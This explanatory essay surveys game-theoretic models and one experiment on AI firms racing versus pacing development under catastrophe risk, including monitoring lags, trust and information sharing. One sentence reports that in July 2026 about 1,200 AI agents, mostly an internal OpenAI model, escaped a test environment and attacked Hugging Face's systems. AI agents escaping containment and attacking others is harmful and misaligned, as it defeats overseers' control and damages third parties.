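Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows from its starting level at that speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Firms at the threshold that develop at speed g are pacing, and they run no risk. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The laggard's capability does not affect the danger, so it can race without adding danger until it catches up.

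A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB).

Each firm's own development raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's development lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance equally. They discount future profit at rate r. Either firm can slow down and speed up again at any time, whereas a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart.

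Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, and the hazard is 0.7 at any distance above the threshold. Both firms start at the threshold, and each earns profit at a rate of 1. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5, so each firm is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but they face the hazard, so each is worth 1/(3 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.37.

The unit of time can be any length. For example, if the firms discount at 30 per cent a year, one unit is ten years and the hazard is 7 per cent a year.

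If the firms race for ever at this hazard, disaster is certain, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it happens within one unit of time. But this risk lowers each firm's value by only 7 per cent, because the firms care very little about profits beyond the first unit.

### How dangerous must racing be?

Suppose both firms slow from racing to pacing. Each firm's growth rate falls by 1 because its own development slows by half, and rises by 0.5 because its rival's does too. The net loss is (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5. Both firms avoid the hazard, so slowing together is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.5.

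A leader that slows down while its rival races on gets nothing in return. It gives up (1 − g)α = 1, so it should slow down only if the hazard is above 1.0. These are the two cut-offs in the main theorem of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, racing is worth 0.43 to each firm, and either firm can secure that much by racing, whatever the other does.
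- Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer the one in which both pace.
- Above 1.0, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. At a hazard of 1.5, racing is worth 0.29, and a leader on the threshold can do better by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

The example's hazard of 0.7 lies in the middle range. If its rival always races, a leader on the threshold races too, because racing is worth 0.37 and pacing for ever would be worth only 0.33, even if the rival never caught up. A firm level with such a rival has even less reason to slow. It would be worth 0.27 if it paced, because its rival's racing would expose it to the disaster anyway.

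If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same cut-offs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In one example from the paper, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, while slowing until a rival that always races catches up is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore does better by racing than by slowing alone, though the difference is only 1.5 per cent.

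Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. When g is 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 1.6, so racing is the only possible outcome at a hazard of 0.7. When g is 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the rivals would not all race at that same hazard. When g is 0.5, a discovery that cut the hazard of racing from 0.7 to 0.4 would bring it below the lower cut-off and end pacing, which is an example of risk compensation.

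Stronger rivalry (a higher β) makes restraint easier here. If β rises from 1 to 1.8, the lower cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.1, because each firm gains more when its rival slows. The upper cut-off does not change. Enmity had the opposite effect in the race between two states, where waiting always ended with one side winning. These firms can stay level for ever, so waiting doesn't bring either of them closer to defeat.

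### Why not break away?

The table shows a firm's value at a hazard of 0.7 if both firms start tied at the threshold and each makes one permanent choice.

| This firm | Its rival | Value of this firm |
|---|---|---|
| paces | paces | 0.40 |
| races | paces | 0.45 |
| paces | races | 0.27 |
| races | races | 0.37 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. But a firm that races gets 0.45 only if its rival sees this and keeps pacing. If the rival responds at once, neither firm can pull ahead, because both have the same top speed, and the firm that raced first gets 0.37 instead of 0.40. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is right about these firms only if they can see and respond to each other's moves. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper, makes the related point that only a model with a time dimension can show whether the threat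 of mutual defection can enforce restraint.

A firm's response to a rival's departure from pacing can be forgiving or unforgiving. Under the paper's pacing strategy, a firm races only while it is behind. If the other firm stops soon enough, both pause until the threshold catches up and then pace again. Under a **grim trigger**, both firms race forever after any departure.

The grim trigger, a threat to race if the rival does, is credible when the hazard is at most 1.0, because a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing, so no threat can sustain lasting restraint. Above 1.0 the firms don't need a threat, since a firm would gain nothing by racing even if its rival never responded.

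Real rivals might not carry out an unforgiving threat. Soon after a breach, both firms would still gain by going back to pacing, and each might expect the other to agree. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, notes that treaty enforcement is generally weak even in repeated games if countries can renegotiate. The forgiving strategy avoids this problem as long as each firm sees the other's speed immediately.

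Both strategies leave open how the firms come to trust each other. Farrell points out in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that the standard theory of such threats covers how firms stick to a common understanding, but assumes they already have one. At a hazard of 0.7, two firms that each expect a race will both race, even though both would rather pace.

Firms may also cooperate in a dangerous way. In the middle range, if a racing firm's profit grows faster than the discount rate and the hazard combined, the paper describes an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing. They accept a risk of disaster because each earns more than it would by pacing. The firms in the example discount the future too heavily for this to work.

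### What the leader must give up

If one firm is behind, the pacing strategy requires it to race until it catches up. A leader on the threshold slows to speed g, and a leader slightly above the threshold may have to stop completely. Once the firms are level and on the threshold, both pace.

The leader loses its advantage and gets a rival that will also hold back. At a hazard of 0.7, a leader on the threshold with a lead of G is worth

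0.333 + 0.067 · exp(−6G)

if it waits. With a lead of 0.05 that comes to 0.383, which is better than the 0.370 from racing. With a lead of 0.15 it is only 0.360, so the leader races for ever. The largest lead it will give up is about 0.098, at which it earns about a third more than the laggard.

This works only if the laggard catches up quickly. Otherwise, the leader would have to wait longer before the two could start pacing, and might not wait at all.

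Restraint also fails if safety is too far behind. Suppose two level firms are a distance D above the threshold. If they pause, the threshold takes D/g to reach them. Their profits don't grow during that time, and the danger remains. Each firm is then worth

0.270 + 0.130 · exp(−7.4D).

This is more than the 0.370 from racing only if D is less than about 0.035. At a distance of 0.10, a pause of 0.2 time units would carry a 13 per cent chance of disaster, but if the firms avoided it, both would be safe for good. They would still race, although the race is certain to end in disaster. A government that cared more about survival than about early profits would choose the pause.

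If the hazard rises gradually, a leader above the threshold may race a little further for extra profit before it stops, but only if the extra danger is small enough.

### How soon must a rival's progress be visible?

AI companies work with internal models that outsiders have not seen. To represent this, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. The model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed.

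A firm can now race in secret for a time L before its rival responds. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps forever because the rival cannot go any faster.

In the example, the cheating firm's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 while its rival is still pacing. After allowing for the discount rate and the hazard, the expected value of that profit shrinks at 3 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 2.2. Once the rival races too, it shrinks at 2.7. Leaving out the first L units of time, when earlier decisions have already fixed both firms' profits, cheating is worth

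(1 − exp(−2.2L))/2.2 + exp(−2.2L)/2.7.

The first term is the profit earned before the rival responds, and the second is the profit after that. They sum to 0.4545 − 0.0842 · exp(−2.2L). Pacing is worth 0.40, so the firms are just willing to pace when exp(−2.2L) = 0.648, or L = 0.197.

Raising the lag from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the value of cheating from 0.387 to 0.411, which is enough to make pacing fail. If one time unit is ten years, pacing holds for lags of up to about two years. The figures are invented, so this is not an estimate for real companies.

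The next table gives the corresponding limits at other hazards.

| Hazard | Largest lead a leader on the threshold will give up | Furthest above the threshold that level firms will pause | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.088 |
| 0.7 | 0.098 | 0.035 | 0.197 |
| 0.8 | 0.172 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| 0.9 | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.609 |
| 1.0 | any | 0.073 | any |

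Just above the lower cut-off, restraint is possible in principle but very fragile, because firms need to be almost level, almost safe and almost completely visible to each other. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Even with a short lag, both firms racing is still an equilibrium in this version of the model.

The assumption that internal models are harmless is doubtful. Holland & Knight reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

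Secret racing is less tempting if hidden models are dangerous. Suppose both firms keep even their internal models at or below the threshold, and one then starts racing in secret. It would face the hazard throughout the lag before it earned anything from the new models. At a hazard of 0.7, it would never gain by cheating, however long the lag. But this would deter the firm only if it recognised the danger of its own unreleased model, and if it cheated anyway, it would expose its rival to a risk the rival could not see.

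### Which assumptions make restraint look too easy?

Limiting the race to two firms probably makes restraint look easier than it is. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, so the real race already has more than two firms. One fast firm above the threshold is enough to expose the rest to disaster, so restraint works only if every firm holds back. If each firm independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, two firms would both hold back 81 per cent of the time, but five would all hold back only 59 per cent of the time.

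Coordination is sometimes possible even among many rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh) shows that its limit on how far firms will go can hold for any number of firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops.

Restraint is harder if firms have to choose between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide their resources between the two. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If there are enough firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

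That model also drops the assumption that nobody controls safety progress, which can help or hinder restraint. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one company credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. But companies may be unwilling to pay for safety knowledge that also benefits their rivals. In the worked example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing to each firm from 0.400 to 0.417. If the research cost 0.02, neither firm would fund it alone, although their combined gain would be 0.033. Restraint would be harder still if the firms needed more capable models to make progress on safety, because pausing would then slow that progress too.

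Knowing where the threshold for catastrophe lies makes it considerably easier for rivals to hold back. Barrett found that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a climate catastrophe if they know exactly what would trigger it and the benefit of avoiding it is large enough, but coordination normally collapses if they are unsure of the trigger point.

Suppose ten countries must each make a cut that costs 5, and a disaster would cost each of them 20. If they know that preventing it takes all ten cuts, a country that expects the other nine to cut will also cut, paying 5 to save 20. Now suppose the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each cut then lowers the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points. That is worth 1 to the country making the cut, less than the 5 it costs, so no country cuts, even though each cut would be worth 10 to the ten countries together.

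Unlike Barrett's countries, which act only once, the two firms can respond to each other over time. That makes a sharp boundary less important, and pacing can still be an equilibrium if the hazard rises gradually from zero. But both firms need to agree on where the danger begins. Suppose they are pacing at a hazard of 0.7 and then learn that the threshold is 0.05 lower than they thought. This change exceeds the 0.035 limit for level firms, so they would race instead of pausing. Bad news about safety could therefore end their restraint when the public most needed it.

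Two other assumptions make restraint look harder than it may be. The first is that development costs nothing. If racing cost a firm a fifth of its profit and pacing cost it a tenth, the hazard above which both firms prefer pacing would fall from 0.5 to 0.22.

The other assumption is that firms care only about profit and lose only their future profits in a disaster. The paper notes that restraint would be easier if they also counted some of the harm to society. Suppose each firm weighed that harm as heavily as losing its own value, which is 0.4 times its current profit if both firms pace. Racing at hazard λ would then be worth (1 − 0.4λ)/(2 + λ), and the lower cut-off would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But concern for society can also make a firm race if it expects its rivals to be careless.

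The race also has no finish line, which makes restraint much easier. A firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up if the leader slows. Each firm holds back because the other would match its speed if it raced ahead. If a short lead could become permanent, for example because the leader's AI had started to speed up its own development, the firm behind could no longer match the leader's speed, and the threat to do so would have little force.

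## Does knowing more about a rival make waiting easier?

At intermediate levels of risk, two firms can both wait only if neither can hide its progress for long, which suggests that openness between rivals can make a race safer. But in an early model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge, progress and ability, and only some of the models let a player respond to what it learns.

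| Model | What a player may know about its rival | What the player can do |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How capable it is | Choose a level of safety, once |
| *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* | How capable it is, though luck also affects who wins | Choose a level of safety, once |
| Stafford and colleagues | How much it knows about the technology | Wait or deploy in every period |
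| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether it has stopped, and how likely it is ever to stop | Stop for good |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How fast it is developing | Speed up or slow down at any time |

### Why ignorance can be safer

In the Armstrong model, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, its chosen level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Differences in capability decide most races when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team that chooses low safety can easily beat a more capable one.

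The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these formulas, and the risk in the first row is zero once μ reaches *en*.

| Teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) |
| their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if μ is below *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
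| everyone's capability, with the best team ahead by Δ | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ is above *e* |

The first formula comes from weighing the benefit of a small cut in safety against the danger it adds. A team that knows nothing raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it has a 1/*n* chance of winning even without the cut, in which case the cut only adds danger. The two effects balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*.

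When everyone's capability is public, the leading team has to take enough risk to discourage the second team from trying to overtake it. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore gives up if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*.

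Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. The table gives the chance of disaster for two pairs of capabilities and the average over all possible pairs.

| Teams know | 1.2 against 1.0 | 1.8 against 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| their own capability | 40% | 10% | 33% |
| both capabilities | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Cutting corners changes who wins only if the teams are close. Teams that know nothing think a close race is unlikely, so they expect that cutting corners would usually add danger without changing the winner. When teams of 1.2 and 1.0 learn how close they are, the leader must run an 80 per cent risk to stay ahead. Public knowledge removes the danger for the unequal pair, because the weaker team sees that it can't catch up, but close pairs are common enough here that the average danger still rises.

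A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. A weak team wins only against another weak team, so the danger comes from races where every team is weak. As μ grows, these races become rare faster than close races do. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the average risk is 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent if they also know their rival's. With μ at 3, the order reverses, with risks of 8 per cent and 16 per cent respectively.

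Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when both capability and enmity matter little, and to keep it secret otherwise, though they note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, since people knew their own resources but not how hard the task would be. A developer that has since learned to measure its own progress can't return to that state, so it can hardly adopt ignorance as a policy.

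Teams in this model can't wait. Each team makes a single choice, its safety does not improve with time, and it can't slow down in response when a rival does. The model therefore shows how knowledge affects the care teams take once they are racing, but not whether knowledge would help them postpone the race.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the Armstrong model even the tiniest lead guarantees victory, which makes a close race very dangerous. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, a peer-reviewed article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, adds luck. Two states choose their safety as before, and *k* is a state's capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

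exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* is the race's **decisiveness**, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When *m* is 1, a state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time. The same lead wins 77 per cent of the time when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises the chance of winning by more. Knowing nothing is never riskier than knowing only one's own capability. Public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information becomes the riskier of the two above a decisiveness of about 6.

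When luck plays a larger role in who wins, safety improves most between rivals who know they are evenly matched. Each has a strong reason to take less care than the other if a small lead decides the race, but that reason weakens if a small lead barely helps. States that know only their own capability can't tell when they are evenly matched, so they respond less to the larger role of luck.

At the main simulation's settings, public information adds little risk even in the most extreme case, where the better performer always wins. Here the Armstrong formulas apply again, and they give a risk of 49.5 per cent whether or not each state knows the other's capability. The case for secrecy therefore holds only when the race is decisive, and it also depends on the enmity between the states and on how much capability matters.

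Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race as an example of public information between close rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States, whose own project had been delayed, hurried to respond and launched a satellite within four months, after a failed attempt in December. Their example of private information is the missile race of the same years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production but did not show his missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000.

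These stories illustrate the model but don't test it. A satellite that failed on the launch pad was no danger to the other side. In the missile race the Americans were misled as well as uninformed, whereas the states in the model have correct beliefs about how capabilities are distributed. A better example of the calming effect is Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the remark from a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*.

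### Where firms stop if they can see each other

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh focus on whether a rival has stopped rather than on its capability. Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits, at a hazard rate that depends on how far the more advanced firm has got. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. It is as though the disaster happens when a firm first reaches some unknown level of technology.

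In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm stops developing as soon as the proportional gain in profit from going further no longer exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if one more month of development would raise all of a firm's later profits by 3 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance of losing them all, the firm should continue. It should stop if the risk rises above 3 per cent or the gain falls below 2 per cent. Each firm calculates its gain as though its rival would go no further. Unlike in the lone developer's rule, the discount rate does not affect when a firm stops, because these firms earn profits while they develop and continuing does not delay those profits.

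If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither firm develops past this point in any equilibrium. A firm still developing alone at that point gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too. Its rival can foresee this, and so can stop without being left behind.

Even when the firms can see each other, they do not stop where they would jointly prefer. In one example from the paper, improving the technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.3 by making the market more valuable and at a further rate of 0.5 by winning the firm a larger share of it. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The paper's formulas give these stopping points.

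| Who decides | Stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms, by agreeing on a common point | 1.0 | 22% |
| One firm whose rival never started | 1.9 | 44% |
| Two rivals that see each other stop | at most 3.5 | at most 78% |

In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, the rivals go all the way to 3.5. Each counts the customers it would take from the other as a gain, although the two together gain nothing when customers switch between them.

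This example also limits the paper's reassuring finding that competition may take a technology little further than a monopolist would. The finding holds in another of its examples, where the firms sell the same product and technology lowers their costs. There the monopolist stops at 0.51 and the rivals at no more than 0.59, so competition raises the chance of disaster from 23 per cent to at most 25 per cent. Competition does far more harm when firms gain from better technology mainly by taking a rival's market share.

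### How slow news keeps a race going

When a firm stops, its rival may not find out right away. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as random, with the news arriving at a constant hazard rate. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind its rival and remains exposed to the disaster. If the delay is long, the firm gains very little by stopping.

The main example starts at a point where both firms should already stop. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The hazard rate is 1, so a year of racing carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster. If both firms stop at once, each is worth ten times its present yearly profit. If both race forever, each is worth 1.18 times that profit. If one firm stops and its rival keeps racing because it never notices, the firm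 that stopped is worth 0.74 times that profit.

Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if news that one firm has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other. In that equilibrium, each firm expects the other to race and would not benefit from stopping alone, so both race even though disaster is certain. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so disaster is not inevitable even when news is this slow.

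The limit is as long as fifteen years because the example makes racing so unattractive that it is worthwhile for one firm to stop alone even if its rival has only a 6 per cent chance of hearing about it before the disaster. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to 7 years, and if the firms also discount at 30 per cent a year, it falls to 2.3 years.

When the news travels faster than the limit, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. They may still hold out for a while, because each would like the other to stop first. With an average news delay of one year, the firm that stops first is worth 4.7 and the firm that stops on hearing the news is worth 6.9. With a delay of one month, the values are 9.1 and 9.6. Faster news reduces the gain from holding out, while every extra month of racing harms both firms as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when news is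 fast enough, the expected distance the firms go past the stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the average news delay.

### When a rival might never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational and would stop if stopping were worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may instead be a "crazy" type that never stops. A real firm might never stop because it did not believe in the danger. In this model, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

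If news takes two years on average in the main example, trust falls into three zones.

- Below about 9 per cent, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium. Stopping is too likely to go unanswered.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once, and another in which they never stop. Each is willing to stop at the same moment as the other, but not to go first.
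- Above about 17 per cent, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival would otherwise be too likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of it falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 per cent trust it is at most about 4 per cent.

In the middle of the three zones of trust, faster news about a rival can first make restraint impossible, then make it possible again as the news gets faster still. The next table is for a firm that believes its rival has about an 8.3 per cent chance of being rational (odds of 9 to 100). Each entry is the firm's expected value, as a multiple of its present yearly profit.

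| Average delay of news | Stop now, with a rational rival doing the same | Race until news that this rival has stopped | Stop first, with a rational rival waiting for news | Race forever against a rival that also races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

When news that a firm has stopped takes 3.3 years to reach its rival, the firm prefers stopping at the same time as its rival (a payoff of 1.51) to waiting for proof that the rival has stopped (1.45), because waiting would mean racing for years. When news takes one year, the firm does better by waiting for proof (1.65 against 1.51). But a rational rival also waits, so neither stops and no proof arrives. The firm won't stop first either, because that is still worse than racing (1.07 against 1.18). When news takes four months, the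 rival would follow soon enough to make stopping first better than racing (1.27 against 1.18).

In this example, stopping together breaks down when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about seven months. Cutting the delay from three years to one would therefore destroy the only safe equilibrium. Faster news has this effect only when trust is low, and it never hurts if the two firms know each other to be rational.

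Even the four-month delay gives little protection to firms that trust each other so little. Fudenberg and Koh's result shows only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 66 per cent. At 50 per cent trust, the same delay lowers that limit to about half of one per cent. But if that level of trust is accurate, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of the two firms is the type that never stops, in which case a disaster is certain whatever the other firm does.

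A firm needs very little trust in its rival to stop first, because the race here is so destructive. With instant news, it will stop first if it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that its rival is rational. With a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30 per cent, that chance must be above 27 per cent.

The assumption that stopping ends all further risk matters more than any of these numbers. A powerful AI model may remain dangerous for as long as people use it. Fudenberg and Koh work out what happens if the hazard stays at the highest level reached. A firm then can't escape the existing hazard by stopping, so it compares its gain from going further with the hazard's growth divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the market-share example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while each of two level firms gains 0.8 by going further. The limit at 3.5 therefore disappears,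 and neither firm would stop at any point. A high but steady hazard doesn't restrain them because it leaves them little to lose.

Permanent stopping is also a strong assumption. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so might keep races going past the stopping point or support an earlier stop, much as the threat to race can support pacing.

### Three things to know about a rival

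A government or company that gathers information about a rival may learn how capable the rival is, whether it has stopped, or whether it would hold back if the other side did. The models give different results about openness mainly because each varies a different one of these three kinds of information.

Knowing how capable a rival is can raise or lower the danger. Rivals that learn they are far apart become less inclined to rush, while those that learn they are level become more inclined to, especially when a small lead is decisive. Even a wide gap is safe only if the laggard gives up, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile and fairly capable laggard takes risks instead. Neither publishing capabilities nor hiding them is therefore a good general remedy.

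News that a rival has stopped is useful only to a player that can still change course. It would not help in the Armstrong model, where every player has already chosen. In *Racing to Ruin*, such news allows one firm's restraint to lead to restraint by the other. That paper and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* both support fast and reliable monitoring between rivals that expect each other to respond. When rivals don't expect a response, a modest improvement in monitoring may only encourage each to wait for the other.

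Inspecting a rival's computers can't fully settle whether the rival would respond, because that concerns something it has not done yet. The other two kinds of knowledge can't replace this one, because at intermediate risk in the pacing model, even firms that hide nothing will race if each expects the other to.

Learning a rival's intentions is less risky than learning its capability, at least in *Racing to Ruin*. If a firm learns that its rival is rational, stopping becomes easier. If it learns that the rival will never stop, it will race too, but this adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm and the rival would have continued anyway. This conclusion would fail if two racing firms were more dangerous than one, a case Fudenberg and Koh mention as a possible extension of their model.

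An inspector who checks whether a company has stopped development will usually also see how much progress it has made. If the companies are level and a small lead would be decisive, telling the rival both facts could start them competing by cutting corners, as Armstrong and colleagues describe. The inspector could avoid this by reporting only whether development has stopped, provided the rival trusts the report.

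## What do rivals do when they face the choice?

The models assume that players calculate correctly and care only about their payoffs. Real people may misjudge a risk, copy each other or hate losing for its own sake. Some evidence of what people do in a race comes from economists and from the archives of biologists. The leaders of AI companies also said a good deal in 2026 about what they would like to do.

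### A race with a private risk

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in anonymous pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's last choice, position and accumulated risk.

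Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a one in five chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe, whatever the other player did.

Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all the player's earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance. The loser ran no risk, and the winner's setback did the loser no harm. The experiment therefore covers private risk but not shared disaster. The technology also never became safer with time, so players were deciding how much care to take and could gain nothing by waiting.

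The table gives a player's expected points if both players stick to one choice for the whole race.

| This player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better plan whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. In the other two versions, a player limited to these two plans does best by matching the rival, as in a coordination game.

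But players could change their minds every round, which gave them a low-risk way to win. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to finish ahead. In a nine-round race in the riskiest version, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises the player's expected points from 59 to 99. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the same choice gives an expected 103 points. The two riskier versions therefore differed much less than their labels suggest.

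The experimenters registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both versions.

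The experimenters added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. In that version participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from each of the other versions is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons). The groups also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version, compared with 23 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent at 90. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex, taste for risk and partners' influence on each other. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people take more care when a private risk is larger.

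### Does falling behind make players reckless?

The results didn't support the experimenters' predictions, so they searched 2,888 individual choices for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals' previous choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe, depending on the version of the analysis.

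Some of this may not be copying, because if some pairs are cautious and others reckless, partners' choices will look alike even if neither player responds to the other. When the analysis allows for each pair's general tendency, as the experimenters' preregistered method does, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplies the odds that a player who has just chosen Safe will choose Unsafe next by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Still, copying would be unsurprising, since many people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments cooperate with those who cooperate and retaliate against those who don't.

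The experimenters also simulated a population in which people imitate successful strategies. Some players always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and the rest open with one or the other and then copy their rival's last choice. When imitation is strong, the most successful strategy depends on the maximum risk. At 10 per cent it is always choosing Unsafe, at 60 per cent it is opening with Unsafe and then copying, and at 90 per cent it is opening with Safe and then copying. These results describe a tendency at most, because the simulation matched the real players best when the experimenters weakened imitation and added a lot of random behaviour.

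The evidence for the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is significant when the analysis includes the player's first choice of the race (*p* = 0.048) but not when it omits that choice (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, each step behind instead lowered the estimated odds by about 16 per cent.

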